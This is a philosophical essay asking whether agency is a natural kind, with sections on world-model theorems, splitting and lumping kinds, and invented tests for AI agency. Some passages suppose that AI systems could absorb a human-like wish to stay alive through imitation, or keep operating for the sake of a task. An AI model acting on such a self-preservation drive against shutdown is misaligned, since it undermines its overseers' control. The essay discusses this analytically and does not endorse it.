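The theory faces a further problem when it moves from goal-directedness to agency, which Babcock and McShea understand as control from within. They conclude that a bacterium has more agency outside a food gradient than inside one, because nothing external is steering it. On their view, a beetle also gains agency when an experimenter covers its eyes, although it then wanders aimlessly, and a hurricane has some agency because its rotating winds shape the eye within it.

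Babcock and McShea welcome these results. They think organisms do best with moderate agency, giving up some control in return for guidance. They point out that the bacterium that stays outside the gradient starves. If they are right, a cause that improves an organism's pursuit of a goal can also reduce its agency. This is awkward for the view that flexible pursuit and self-initiated activity belong to one cluster. The two might still increase together across species, because an animal with more levels of internal control can usually pursue more kinds of goals.

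### Why a capable agent needs a model

Some of the information that guides an animal comes from inside it. Desert ants use the sky to tell which way they are walking, but they seem to measure distance by their own steps. When researchers attached stilts to the legs of ants that had just found food, the ants walked past their nest on the way home. So an ant has something like a very simple model of where it is.

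In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that under certain conditions any agent good enough at a wide range of tasks must contain a world model. By "world model" they mean an estimate, with limited error, of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists other uses of the term, which range from video generators to learned simulators. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, by contrast, argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need models of the world, because an agent can consult the world itself.

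Their theorem has four main assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, and the probabilities don't change over time.
- The agent has at least two possible actions and doesn't choose between them at random.
- For every goal with up to n steps, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If δ is 0, the agent is perfect, and if δ is 0.5, it does at least half as well as the best possible.

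A goal can also include alternatives. One of their examples is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult, a competent robot will look for the engineer, so its choice is evidence about its chances of success.

The proof uses many such choices to extract the probabilities. Suppose a door opens 70 per cent of the time when a robot pushes it, and we want to work out this figure by watching the robot. We offer it two goals. For the first, it must step left and then push the door ten times, and it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. For the second, it must step right and then push ten times, and it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. We can tell from its first step which goal it has chosen.

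We ask this for every k from 0 to 10. When k is 2, a good robot steps right, because the door will almost certainly open more than twice. When k is 9, it steps left. A perfect robot switches from right to left when k reaches 7, so we estimate the probability as 0.7. A robot that does only half as well as the best possible could switch at 6, 7 or 8, which would give an estimate of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

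If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)] )

Ten pushes make a goal with 21 steps, since each push counts as two steps and the move left or right adds one. For the robot with δ = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.2 with ten pushes and about 0.02 with a thousand. So even an agent that fails much more often than the best possible one must contain accurate information if it keeps performing that well on long enough goals. It can still be wrong about rare events. If the door opens once in a thousand pushes, the robot may behave as if it never opens.

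Real agents often fail completely at some goals, which makes δ equal to 1 and the bound useless. Richens and colleagues therefore trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of them failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

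### What the theorem does for the cluster view

The theorem implies that anything that flexibly pursues long goals has an internal model, so one property on the list follows from another. Boyd's second clause says that a cluster can hold together either because some of its properties favour others or because underlying processes maintain it. A result like this satisfies the clause in the first way, without requiring agents to share an origin or construction.

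Boyd also requires the properties to occur together contingently. The mathematical proof that anything good at long tasks must have a model is compatible with this, because whether anything in the world becomes good at long tasks is contingent. Whatever makes something good at them must also give it a model. Richens and colleagues suggest that training an AI system on varied tasks could do this, and that a risk of death, which leaves an animal only one attempt at a task, could have done it in nature.

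If a new system flexibly pursues long-term goals, that is much stronger evidence that it has a model than having a good model would be that it is an agent. A weather simulator, for example, models the atmosphere but doesn't pursue any outcome.

The theorem also doesn't cover agents with short horizons. Richens and colleagues prove that one can't recover the probabilities from an agent that is perfect at goals it must achieve with its next action. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. A simple organism that always responds to its present surroundings could therefore do very well without such a model.

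The theorem shows only that the information in an agent's model is present in its choices, not that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal would satisfy the theorem. The proof holds whether the agent learned the information or a programmer put it there. Because someone else supplies the goals, the theorem also doesn't show whether the agent has preferences of its own or would do anything without instructions.

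*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided they do more than half as well as the best possible. An agent that did exactly half as well could choose between the two goals by coin toss every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. The extension also covers agents that can't see which state they are in, but the result there is strange, because after its first choice such an agent could wander at random and achieve its goal without knowing it. If its goals concerned only what it could observe, it wouldn't need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes also thinks the result might fail if the agent had to save time, as real agents usually do.

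The assumption that an agent is equally competent at all goals is another difficulty. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its goal and present state can't keep its failure rate below any fixed level short of total failure as goals get longer. They therefore test an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time. An agent that shops online may know exactly what happens when it logs in but be quite wrong about pages it never needs. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) assumes good average performance on a range of predictions instead of competence at every goal, and proves that this too requires an internal state that carries predictive information. These results make the connection between competence and models more realistic but also patchier, as one would expect of a property cluster.

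Other properties of agents support each other less strictly. A system that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea might pay a little for each exchange and end up with the drink it started with. Pursuing an outcome for a month also requires wanting roughly the same thing at the end of the month as at the beginning. But many actions take only a few seconds and don't require such stable preferences, and an animal can reasonably prefer food to sleep in the morning and sleep to food at night. Goals can also support self-maintenance, because a system that stops operating before it finishes a task will usually fail at it. So even a system with no metabolism has a reason to keep operating, but only while it has a task left to finish.

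### Reward, imitation and demand

Training an AI system by reward strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. If the tasks are long and varied, training favours trying another approach after a setback, keeping track of progress and predicting the effects of actions. It may therefore produce flexible pursuit of goals and internal models together. If the tasks are short or very similar, a collection of habits may be enough to earn the reward. Most tasks also begin with an instruction, so training does little to encourage the system to start anything by itself.

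Some developers train the internal model directly instead of leaving it to emerge from reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes how to train language models to predict what an environment will do next. It covers both a separate simulator that an agent can practise on and a single system that predicts and acts. Since developers can build the simulator separately, a particular AI agent may sometimes have an internal model because they chose to include one.

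Imitation could also keep the properties of agents together. Language models first learn to predict text, most of which people wrote, and these properties already occur together in people. A story about someone who wants revenge usually describes her plans, her setbacks and her second attempt. A model that predicts such stories well has to reproduce these connections, even those involving properties that no later task will reward, such as a wish to stay alive. Text also varies so much that a good predictor has to pick up new patterns within a single document, which is a limited kind of learning.

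AI systems have no biological ancestor in common with us, but they copy us, which is the nearest thing they have to shared descent from living agents. Copying can explain a similarity as well as inheritance can, but it may reproduce only superficial features. A model can describe a plan without being able to carry it out. The same model can also write both a miser and a saint convincingly, so a character's preferences needn't be the system's own.

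Commercial demand gives developers a reason to combine planning, memory and access to tools in one product, because customers will pay for a system that finishes a task without supervision. Such a product resembles Khalidi's widgets, whose properties occurred together only because a blueprint specified them, except that some of its properties support each other anyway. A memory of failed attempts makes planning more effective, whereas a widget's weight did nothing for its length.

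Demand also works against parts of the cluster. Someone who pays for a system to book flights doesn't want it to form its own preferences about where to go, and most customers want to be able to switch it off. Demand favours initiative within a task much more than self-chosen goals.

### Which causes come first?

Some alignment researchers sort the constraints on possible agents into three types, which they call thinghood, natural selection and reason. Thinghood requires a system to last long enough, and stay separate enough from its surroundings, to count as one thing. This is difficult because the system also has to take in food and information. Reason covers principles such as the laws of probability, which hold in every environment but matter only to systems sophisticated enough to use them.

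These constraints probably took effect in that order in the history of life. Natural selection can't explain the first things that lasted, because it requires a population to select from. It also took a long time to produce animals that could reason. The later constraints affected the earlier ones, as when people use reason to change the conditions under which they and other species evolve.

Designers don't have to follow this evolutionary order. A language model can discuss probability theory without doing anything to repair the computers it runs on. The order therefore helps explain how organisms became agents, but it gives no reason to expect an AI system that reasons well to have the properties that evolved earlier.

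These researchers would like explanations as good as the one biologists have for the size of bacteria. DNA takes up most of the room in very small cells, and the machinery that makes proteins does in very large ones, so biologists can calculate roughly how small or large a bacterium can be. The few bacteria outside these limits get there by being unusual in some other way, such as the giant ones that consist almost entirely of a store of nutrients. The world-model theorem is the closest thing to this for agency, because it rules out long-range competence without a model.

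The table lists the main causes that favour each property in organisms and in AI systems.

| Property | In organisms | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible pursuit of an outcome | Selection, feedback, self-maintenance, outside guidance | Reward, imitation, demand |
| Internal models | Selection for long or varied tasks, which require models | Reward for long tasks, imitation, deliberate training in prediction |
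| Learning | Selection where conditions change | Imitation of varied text, demand for systems that cope with new tasks |
| Self-initiated activity | Selection, self-maintenance | Demand for systems that work unsupervised |
| Stable preferences | The usefulness of consistency in long pursuits | The same, and developers' efforts to make products consistent |
| Self-maintenance | The organisation of living things, which selection preserves and refines | The usefulness of staying in operation, imitation of people who want to live |

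Flexible pursuit has the most support. Several causes also favour internal models, although selection and reward do so largely by favouring competence at long tasks. Stable preferences in organisms depend mainly on consistency being useful, and self-initiated activity in AI systems depends mainly on customer demand. If customers preferred systems that waited for instructions at every step, AI systems would probably lose much of their initiative but keep their models of the world.

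## Is agency one kind, several kinds or none?

A dog, a company and an AI system can all pursue an outcome flexibly, but they rely on such different mechanisms that they might belong to three kinds rather than one. A dog trying to get into the kitchen relies on a nervous system that natural selection shaped and experience keeps adjusting. A company that has lost a supplier relies on people who hold meetings, read contracts and spend a budget. An AI system that reads an error message and tries something else relies on a huge set of numbers that training has adjusted.

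### Splitting and lumping

*Mechanisms and natural kinds* (Craver 2009) states and then criticises a rule that Boyd's theory seems to imply for such cases. Under this rule, if more than one mechanism explains a cluster of properties, scientists should split it into smaller clusters with one mechanism each. They should lump two supposedly different kinds together if a single mechanism explains both.

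Splitting agency would put dogs, companies and AI systems into three kinds, with no obvious place to stop. An octopus's brain evolved almost entirely separately from a dog's, so octopuses would need their own kind. Companies might need to be split too, since a shop with one owner makes decisions very differently from a corporation with a board.

Lumping by shared mechanism also gives odd results. A company's plans come from human brains, which have a lot in common with dogs' brains, so perhaps the company and the dog belong together after all. The network that runs an AI agent may also write sonnets on request, which would make the agent and the sonnet-writer one kind, although only the agent has to keep going after a setback.

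Whether agency is one kind, several or none therefore depends on which mechanism we look at first. Craver thinks this is true of kinds in general, and that human convention enters "partly but ineliminably" into deciding which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins.

The hardest decision to avoid is which mechanisms count as the same type. If we describe the mechanism of agency simply as feedback, a dog, a company and an AI system all share it, but so does a thermostat. If we describe the dog's mechanism down to the connections between its neurons, not even two puppies from the same litter share it. Craver argues that nothing in the world determines the right level of detail between these extremes, and that people choose one according to what they want to predict, explain or control.

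One could look for a level in between, such as any process that learns from past attempts which actions lead to which results. Dogs and companies have such a process, AI systems go through one in training, and thermostats have none. This looks promising, but we would need a reason to choose that level other than that it gives the answer we wanted.

Where we draw the boundaries of the mechanism also matters. When a person tells an AI system to book a flight, the goal comes from inside the mechanism only if we count the person as part of it.

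*In Response to Craver* (2016), an essay on a philosophy blog, replies that Boyd's followers already accept most of this. It compares the world to a sheet of grid paper. People can colour the squares in many different patterns, and no pattern is the correct one, but they have to follow the lines. The reply is faithful to Boyd, who said that a kind is natural only relative to a field's inferences. It also implies that there may be no single answer to whether a dog and a company are the same kind of thing.

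### Wings and vitamins

Boyd never required each kind to have a single mechanism. At least four processes keep dogs similar to one another, and he counted all of them as mechanisms. Some of his defenders argue that critics misread his theory when they treat it as a test that a category must pass before scientists may use it, and when they assume that the mechanisms behind a kind must be uniform. Requiring uniformity would exclude functional kinds, whose members do the same job through different mechanisms, and the sciences rely on many such kinds.

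*In Response to Craver* proposes sorting mechanisms by their effects, whatever their parts. This criterion is too permissive for agency. If anything that produces flexible pursuit of goals counts as the same mechanism, then all agents share a mechanism by definition, and we learn nothing about them from the fact that they do.

Functional kinds are a better defence, but they differ a lot in how much they let us predict. In *Is Emotion a Natural Kind?*, the philosopher Paul Griffiths gives the example of bat and bird wings, which have similar aerodynamic properties although they evolved separately and have very different internal structures. Someone who knows how a bird's wing produces lift can predict a good deal about how a bat's wing will behave in a wind tunnel, but not that it is made of skin stretched between long fingers.

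Vitamins are much less alike. People need them but can't make them in their bodies, or can make them only in favourable conditions, as with vitamin D and sunlight. Beyond that, they are different chemicals that do different things, and a shortage of one causes a different disease from a shortage of another. A doctor who knew everything about vitamin C would still have to study vitamin B12 from the beginning. Griffiths thinks the best answer to "what is a vitamin?" is to describe the main ones and how they differ.

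The appeal to functional kinds therefore shows that agency could be one kind despite its different machinery, but not that it is one. Wings have more in common than their function because anything that flies must meet the same physical requirements. Agency would be similar if anything that pursues goals had to meet comparable requirements. The theorem that competence at long tasks requires a world model describes one of these. If there are very few others, agents are more like vitamins, which have little in common beyond their function.

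Even at best, we should expect the similarities to be shallow. Griffiths explains that when two animals inherit a trait from a common ancestor, it usually works in much the same way in both. A chimpanzee's threat display doesn't look much like human anger, but the same muscles move in the same order. Traits that merely serve the same purpose tend to have less in common the more closely we examine how they work. Fear makes both rats and octopuses avoid danger, but there is little reason to expect their brains to produce it in the same way. Studying dogs may therefore help us predict how a company or an AI system will respond to an obstacle, but it probably won't help us find the part that produces the response.

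### Two sorts of anger

Griffiths argued that psychologists should stop treating emotion as a single thing. In his main example, you are waiting outside a nightclub when someone pokes you hard in the back. You spin round with a threatening face, and your body gets ready for a fight. Then you see that a woman has tripped and is smiling an apology, and your anger ends. This kind of anger is quick and automatic, occurs in every human culture, and comes from old parts of the brain that we share with many other vertebrates.

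He contrasts this with someone who thinks about her failing marriage and feels deep guilt. The guilt depends on a complicated understanding of her situation. It can last through a long negotiation with her husband and their lawyers, and it helps her decide which demands to give in to.

Two sorts of evidence persuaded Griffiths that these are different kinds. First, the quick emotions can occur without the more thoughtful ones and even contradict them. Someone with a phobia can be terrified of a spider while knowing that it is harmless. Second, findings about a quick emotion can carry over to other species without carrying over to the more thoughtful emotions. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux based a widely accepted account of fear in the human brain largely on studies of rats, but nobody expects those studies to explain guilt about a marriage. Griffiths concludes that "emotion" is like "jade",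 and that scientists have to investigate each kind of emotion separately.

Similar evidence could justify splitting agency into several kinds. People who have recently moved house sometimes drive to their old address while fully intending to go home, which suggests that habit and planning are separate ways of pursuing a goal. If the two had little else in common, that would be a reason to treat them as different kinds. It would matter more if findings about some agents did not apply to others. Psychologists know a lot about when animals give up on a goal that is no longer rewarded. If none of this knowledge helped to predict when companies or AI systems give up, and most other findings about animals did not apply to them either, then "agent" would cover several kinds.

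Not everyone accepted Griffiths's conclusion. Louis Charland used the same theory of kinds to argue that emotion is a natural kind, because all emotions are felt evaluations of a situation and a few general principles apply to them. Griffiths replied that felt evaluations are such a broad category that one should look for different processes within it. Loaiza, in *Emoções Animais Não-Humanas*, defends a functional account of animal emotions and thinks that attention to shared ancestry would cut off promising research.

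### Should psychologists do without concepts?

Edouard Machery made a similar argument about concepts, which is perhaps more surprising, since psychologists who study thinking could hardly avoid the word "concept". In a précis of *Doing without Concepts*, Machery (2009) defines a concept of something as a body of information about it that people keep in long-term memory and use by default in most of their thinking.

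Your information about birds might include a prototype, exemplars and a theory. A prototype summarizes what birds are typically like, for example that they have feathers and fly. Exemplars are memories of particular birds, such as an aunt's parrot. A theory contains causal or general knowledge, such as why birds have wings.

The evidence came from experiments on how people sort things. *Are concepts a natural kind?* (Löhr 2023) groups the results under three effects. People recognise a typical bird faster than an unusual one, as if they were comparing it with a prototype. They also often judge a new case by its likeness to a particular one they remember, which suggests that they use exemplars. And they sometimes sort things by causes rather than appearances. If a party guest jumps into the pool with her clothes on, we conclude that she is drunk, because that would explain what she did, even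 if she doesn't look like a typical drunk.

Machery argues that prototypes, exemplars and theories differ too much in the type of information they store and in what the mind does with it to be one natural kind, and that psychologists should probably drop the word "concept". Löhr notes that Machery doesn't discuss whether a shared causal mechanism holds the properties together, although Boyd's theory requires one. He also thinks Machery looked at the wrong properties. In Löhr's view, pieces of information form a unit because of how they are connected in memory, and the three types have no important differences in this respect. If so, concepts could still be a natural kind.

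The equivalent of Machery's experiments for agency would be a set of tests that divided agents into groups. Suppose some AI systems keep working on a blocked task because training rewarded them for finishing, and others because they are imitating a stubborn character. Changing the character in the instructions should then make the second group give up but have little effect on the first. If researchers found many differences like this, they would do better with two narrower terms than with "agent". A single difference wouldn't be enough, because two breeds of dog can respond differently to the same command though they belong to the same species.

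### Lambs and cookie cutters

Arguments over whether emotions and concepts are natural kinds have gone on for a long time. Taylor, in *Emotions, Concepts and the Indeterminacy of Natural Kinds*, thinks they persist because the two sides require different amounts of similarity. Dan Weiskopf, who defends concepts as a kind, points out that they all combine with other concepts, as "wooden" and "spoon" do in "wooden spoon". Machery replies that prototypes, exemplars and theories play different roles when concepts combine. Both are right, and Boyd's theory doesn't settle the dispute because it doesn't specify how many properties the members of a kind must share or how specific those properties must be. Taylor calls the theory a bad cookie cutter, though it may still be a good account of what natural kinds are.

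Taylor proposes looking at which categories a science relies on when it makes successful predictions. In one set of experiments, researchers predicted that a sudden event would startle a lamb and speed up its heart, and that an unfamiliar event would make it turn and look. The predictions succeeded, but they relied on two narrow categories, the detection of suddenness and the detection of novelty. The broad idea that emotions evaluate situations motivated the experiments, but the researchers didn't test it.

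Taylor counts this as neither a clear success nor a clear failure for the category of emotion, and concludes that there is no fact yet about whether emotion is a natural kind. This differs from saying that the category has borderline members, because a category with sharp boundaries could have the same status.

One could doubt whether this follows. Taylor holds that something is a kind partly because of its role in successful science. Someone who thinks that kinds depend only on causes in the world, whether or not anyone has studied them, would say only that we don't yet know whether agency is a kind. Corns uses a more liberal criterion, by which a kind is natural if it is useful for scientific explanation and prediction. Modest usefulness might be enough to meet it.

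Taylor's method is useful whichever view is right. For example, a safety tester might correctly predict that an AI system will look for another way in when a login fails. If she predicted this because the system was pursuing a goal, her prediction relied on the category of agents. If she had to know that the system's training consisted of long programming tasks, it relied mostly on a narrower category.

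Agency could also be one kind and several at once. Mammals are a kind and so are dogs, but we can predict much more about an animal from knowing that it is a dog than from knowing only that it is a mammal. Griffiths counts any category that lets us predict better than chance as minimally natural, but wants scientists to look for categories that do much better. Agency could be a natural kind by the minimal standard and still be less useful than animal agency or corporate agency. But the broad category wouldn't be worth keeping if the narrower ones let us make all the same predictions and more.

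### Agents in pieces

The evidence against treating emotion and concepts as kinds was that things that seemed to belong together turned out to be separable. The parts of an agent can be separated too. Some AI researchers distinguish goals, awareness of the situation, the ability to plan, and the means to carry plans out. We usually find all four in one person, but different people or systems can supply them.

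A career coach's client supplies the goals and the facts, and the coach supplies a plan. A patient in a coma supplies only wishes, and a doctor does everything else. A freelancer who builds a website from a client's brief plans the details without knowing all the reasons for the work. Route-finding software can plan a journey without information about why the traveller wants to make it.

These researchers expect people to build AI systems that divide the features of an agent in many such ways. One part might hold a written goal, another might gather information and a third might make plans, with ordinary software passing messages between them. The planner might have no goals of its own. A person can work out how a burglar would get into her house without wanting to burgle it, and a machine could perhaps do the same for any goal someone gave it. But it might be difficult in practice to build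 a good general planner that doesn't acquire goals of its own.

Agency can be a homeostatic property cluster kind even if a system can plan without having goals. Boyd requires the properties of a kind to occur together only contingently, so they must be able to occur apart. We still expect dogs to have fur, although some breeds are hairless. A planner without goals might likewise be an exception that took special effort to build.

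The case for treating agency as one kind would be weaker if its properties often occurred separately. Suppose that 95 out of every 100 systems that can make good long-term plans also persist when something gets in the way, but only 20 out of every 100 other systems do. If we discover that a new system plans well, we then have an excellent reason to expect it to persist. But if developers sold enough planners that lack persistence to bring the first figure down to 20 as well, we would learn nothing about a system's persistence from its planning. The properties could still cluster in animals, in which case agency would be a natural kind in biology but not in software.

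A defender of the cluster might say that the features haven't separated, because the coach and the client together have all four. This reply raises Craver's problem about boundaries again, and we shouldn't draw the boundary wherever it saves the theory. When the coach falls ill, the client looks for another, which suggests that the client was the agent and the coach was a source of help. If a planner in an AI system broke down and nothing in the rest of the system tried to replace it or work around the loss, it would be more natural to say that only the whole had been an agent.

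Systems that keep these parts separate may also work less well, as large bureaucracies often do. Good plans often include finding something out, so a planner needs some control over what the system observes. In a divided system, it may have to send a request to another part each time. This disadvantage would be a cause that favours whole agents over divided ones, although nobody knows how large it is.

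Neuroscientists sometimes draw a stronger conclusion from a separation, even a very rare one. Surgeons treated a patient known as H. M. for severe epilepsy by removing the hippocampus from both sides of his brain. Afterwards he could learn new skills but couldn't retain new facts or remember new events. This helped convince researchers that memory for facts and memory for skills are different kinds.

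H. M.'s case was evidence that the two kinds of memory depend on different processes. It didn't show how often one occurs without the other, and nearly everyone has both. A planner without goals would likewise be evidence that planning and wanting depend on different processes, but it wouldn't show how often they occur separately.

Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, accepts the conclusion about memory but denies that separate mechanisms always justify splitting a kind. Biologists still treated mice as one kind after discovering that a mouse contains innumerable separate mechanisms. Craver explains this by distinguishing activities from things. An activity such as remembering has a mechanism that explains it, but nobody looks for a single mechanism that explains a thing such as a mouse. Agents are things too, so they could be one kind even if planning and learning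 depend on unrelated processes. Pursuing a goal, however, is an activity, and it could still turn out to be several activities, as remembering did.

### Is there anything more than the pieces?

The forum writer who denied that agency is a natural kind takes a more radical view, modelled on Parfit's account of personal identity. In Parfit's best-known example, a machine scans your body, destroys it and builds an exact copy on Mars. Parfit thought that once we know how the person on Mars is connected to you, through memory, character and so on, there is no deeper fact about whether that person is you. In everyday life these connections run from one person to one later person, so "the same person" conveniently sums them up, but it no longer does if the machine makes two copies.

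On this view, when we ask whether an AI system is an agent, we are asking several other questions about how it makes decisions and acts on them. The word "agent" sums up the answers well enough for people, but it could mislead us about an AI system, because the answers may not combine as they usually do in people.

Boyd could accept nearly all of this. A gold bar is nothing more than its atoms and their arrangement, and gold is still a natural kind. Whether a word names a kind depends on whether the facts it sums up tend to go together, and Parfit's argument doesn't show that they don't. In ordinary life, bodily continuity and continuity of memory go together very reliably. The analogy still gives a good reason for caution, because although Parfit's copying machine is imaginary, people are already building systems that have some features of an agent and lack others.

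One commenter worried that the argument would prove too much if it held agency to a higher standard than other concepts in biology. The post's examples support this worry, because the writer compares agency to other useful constructs, including money, weeds, temperature and species. A standard that excludes species is much stricter than Boyd's, which doesn't require a sharp boundary. Weeds are a better example for the writer, since a weed is roughly a plant that somebody doesn't want, but even weeds tend to grow fast and spread easily.

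Craver discusses a parallel argument about the self. A disc looks up to 30 per cent bigger among small discs than among large ones. But when people reach for the disc, their finger and thumb open by the right amount, so the surrounding discs don't affect whatever guides the hand. After carbon monoxide damaged her brain, a patient known as DF could no longer recognise shapes by sight, but she could still put a letter through a slot. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran inferred from such cases that the single self in charge of our lives is an illusion.

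Craver asks why the self can't just be the bundle of these capacities. H. M. lost one of them, and we don't think he lost his self. Anyone who thinks that agents are real can give the same reply about agency. But Craver describes the capacities of a self as only loosely associated, and if the features of agents were that loosely associated, we couldn't infer much from one to another.

The writer's worry about utility maximisers stems from a common argument that any other preferences would expose an agent to losing trades, like those between tea, coffee and water. As a counterexample, the writer describes someone who prefers being a good lawyer to being a bad one, and a good writer to a bad one, but who neither prefers one career to the other nor thinks them exactly equal. Such a person can't lose through these preferences as long as they never give up their present career for one that isn't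 strictly better.

Several commenters accepted much of this but thought it was about rationality, not agency. They seem to be right. If agents don't generally turn into maximisers, maximising doesn't belong in the cluster, and the other properties may occur together just as reliably without it.

The writer was also concerned that describing AI systems as agents could change them. The writer reports that the physicist Leo Szilard told workers on the Manhattan Project to think of enriched uranium as a mule that was trying to kick them, which was useful advice and had no effect on the uranium. But AI systems learn from text, including text about AI, so if enough of it describes them as single-minded pursuers of goals, they may become more like that description. This may well be a good reason to write about them differently, but it doesn't count against agency being a natural kind, because in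 Boyd's terms it would be one more cause that holds the properties of agents together.

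## Does knowing that something is an agent support predictions about it?

If agency is a natural kind, finding some of an agent's properties in a new system should help us predict the others. Few researchers have tested this directly. Biologists have mostly argued about whether the concept of agency is useful in research, and AI researchers have measured some of the relevant properties one at a time.

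### A hundred invented systems

The following example shows how a direct test could work. All the numbers in it are invented.

A tester has each of 100 AI systems keep a warehouse stocked. She records whether each system plans ahead, such as by ordering before the shelves are empty, and whether it recovers from obstacles, such as a supplier closing down. Then she moves every system to a hospital pharmacy, a setting new to all of them. Some systems still try to keep the shelves full. Others repeat a habit that worked in the warehouse, such as ordering every Monday.

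In the pharmacy, 40 of the 100 systems keep their target. Of the 30 systems that both planned ahead and recovered from obstacles, 27 (90%) do, compared with 13 (about 19%) of the other 70. If these numbers hold for systems outside the sample, seeing a new system plan ahead and recover from obstacles is a very good reason to expect it to keep its target.

They may not hold, because thirty systems is a small sample, and a result of 27 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.74 to 0.97. The uncertainty is greater if many of the systems run on the same underlying model, since thirty products built on three models are closer to three independent observations than to thirty.

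The sample might also be biased. Suppose the tester found most of her successful systems in a catalogue that lists only premium assistants that seem to have all three properties, and most of the others among students' homework projects. The three properties would then occur together in her sample even if they were unrelated in AI systems generally. Counting more carefully wouldn't reveal the bias, because a biased sample and a real causal link can produce the same table.

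The tester can distinguish these two explanations by disabling planning in the 27 successful systems, perhaps by making each one choose its next action without forming or storing a plan. She then puts them in another new setting. If planning helps a system keep its target, many of them should now lose it, and perhaps only 12 of the 27 will succeed. If the catalogue produced the pattern, nearly all 27 should still succeed, because the publisher's choices don't affect what happens in her laboratory.

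She also needs a control, because disabling planning might simply damage the system. A dog with a broken leg won't fetch a ball, but that doesn't mean its interest in the ball is located in its leg. So she should separately disable something with no obvious connection to targets, such as the ability to read images, and check that this does less harm.

If disabling planning didn't make a system's targets less steady, agency could still be a homeostatic property cluster kind. A single cause, such as training on long and varied tasks, might produce both planning and steady targets. To check this, the tester would have to train new systems with and without such tasks and see whether the two properties still occur together.

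She should also compare agency with simpler predictors. If the size of the underlying model predicts target-keeping just as well, and knowing whether a model plans doesn't improve predictions among models of the same size, then she can make her predictions without the category of agents.

Manolo Martínez, whose work on informationally connected property clusters develops Boyd's theory, measures co-occurrence in a more general way. On his version, properties form a cluster when they carry information about one another, so that learning some of them reduces our uncertainty about the rest. In the invented example, let T be whether a system keeps its target and A whether it both plans and recovers. The uncertainty about T is 0.971 bits at first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Once the tester knows A, it falls to 0.625 bits on average. The information that A carries about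 T is the difference:

I(A; T) = H(T) − H(T | A) = 0.971 − 0.625 = 0.346 bits

So A removes a little over a third of the uncertainty. Martínez developed his approach partly to deal with species whose members come in several forms. Most ants in a colony have no wings, but learning that an ant has wings helps a lot in predicting whether it can mate and found a colony. His approach could suit agency, whose supposed members differ even more than ants do. But information measures association, so a biased sample can inflate it as easily as the figure of 0.9.

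### Testing intelligence as a cluster

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) describes how to test AI systems for a homeostatic property cluster, though the cluster is general intelligence rather than agency. He treats intelligence as a set of abilities, such as reasoning, memory and perception, plus the mechanisms that keep them together under stress. He objects to tests that score a system only once. If a model gets 70 per cent on reasoning problems today and 30 per cent on similar ones tomorrow, after its developers have cleared its session, the first score measured something that didn't last.

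He therefore proposes three indices of stability, each running from 0 to 1.

- Profile stability is whether a system keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses when testers reword the questions, wait a few days or take away its tools.
- Durable learning is how much of what the system learned in one session it still knows one, three and seven days later, without notes.
- Error decay is whether the system makes fewer mistakes over about five attempts with feedback. A system that goes from 80 per cent errors to 20 per cent, and never gets worse on the way, scores 0.75.

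To combine them, Reynolds multiplies the three and takes the cube root. A system that scores 0.9 for profile stability, 0.9 for error decay and 0.2 for durable learning gets

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2)^(1/3) ≈ 0.54

An ordinary average would be 0.67. The lower score of 0.54 reflects his view that a system can't make up for forgetting everything by being good at correcting itself. That may be true, but the formula assumes it, so the score isn't evidence that the three kinds of stability depend on one another.

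Reynolds points out that the profile index depends on the correlation between a system's scores before and after the disturbance, so a system whose scores all fall by half still gets a perfect 1. He recommends reporting the overall drop as well.

Another difficulty with using these indices to look for a kind is that they measure whether one system keeps its own abilities over time, while a natural kind requires abilities to go together across many systems. For example, a system could keep a bizarre combination of abilities perfectly for years.

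His proposed experiments are closer to what the cluster view needs. He suggests weakening one ability at a time, for example by limiting how much a system can store, and measuring the damage to the others. He also makes testable predictions, including that models with poor durable learning will lose more of their skill at new multi-step problems after three days than those with good durable learning, even if both groups start with the same reasoning scores. He accepts that if the two groups do equally well, his account is wrong about how memory and reasoning are related.

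The scores in his paper are only illustrations, and he doesn't report that any system, or intelligence in general, has passed the test he proposes. Showing that intelligence passes also wouldn't show that agency does, because a system could reason and remember extremely well and still do nothing until someone asked it a question. But one could replace his list of abilities with planning, recovery from obstacles, steady targets and self-initiated activity, and run much the same experiments.

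### Wounds, marsupials and hares

Biologists have had much longer to find out whether the concept of agency is useful. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue that the concept has not produced its own research programme. They are criticising the view that every organism, with or without a nervous system, has a capacity for goal-directed and self-determining activity that neither its mechanisms nor natural selection can explain.

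Much of their evidence consists of cases where the concept of agency seems to add nothing. For example, saying that the body pursues the goal of healing a wound doesn't help anyone predict when healing will go wrong, as it does in some tumours. Biologists make progress by studying the signals that start clotting, then inflammation, then cell growth, because they can interfere with each signal and see what changes.

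The bacterium *Escherichia coli* switches to digesting lactose when lactose is available and glucose is scarce. Biologists have a detailed model of this switch, in which one regulator responds to lactose and another to glucose, and calling the switch a choice doesn't improve the model.

Thinking of an organism as an agent might sometimes lead to a wrong prediction. In *Antechinus*, a group of small marsupials, the males mate so frantically that they develop anaemia and internal bleeding and die soon after the breeding season. Males live longer if experimenters keep them away from females. Someone who expected an agent to look after itself would have wrongly predicted that the males would mate less frantically. Natural selection explains their behaviour if males that mate this way leave more offspring.

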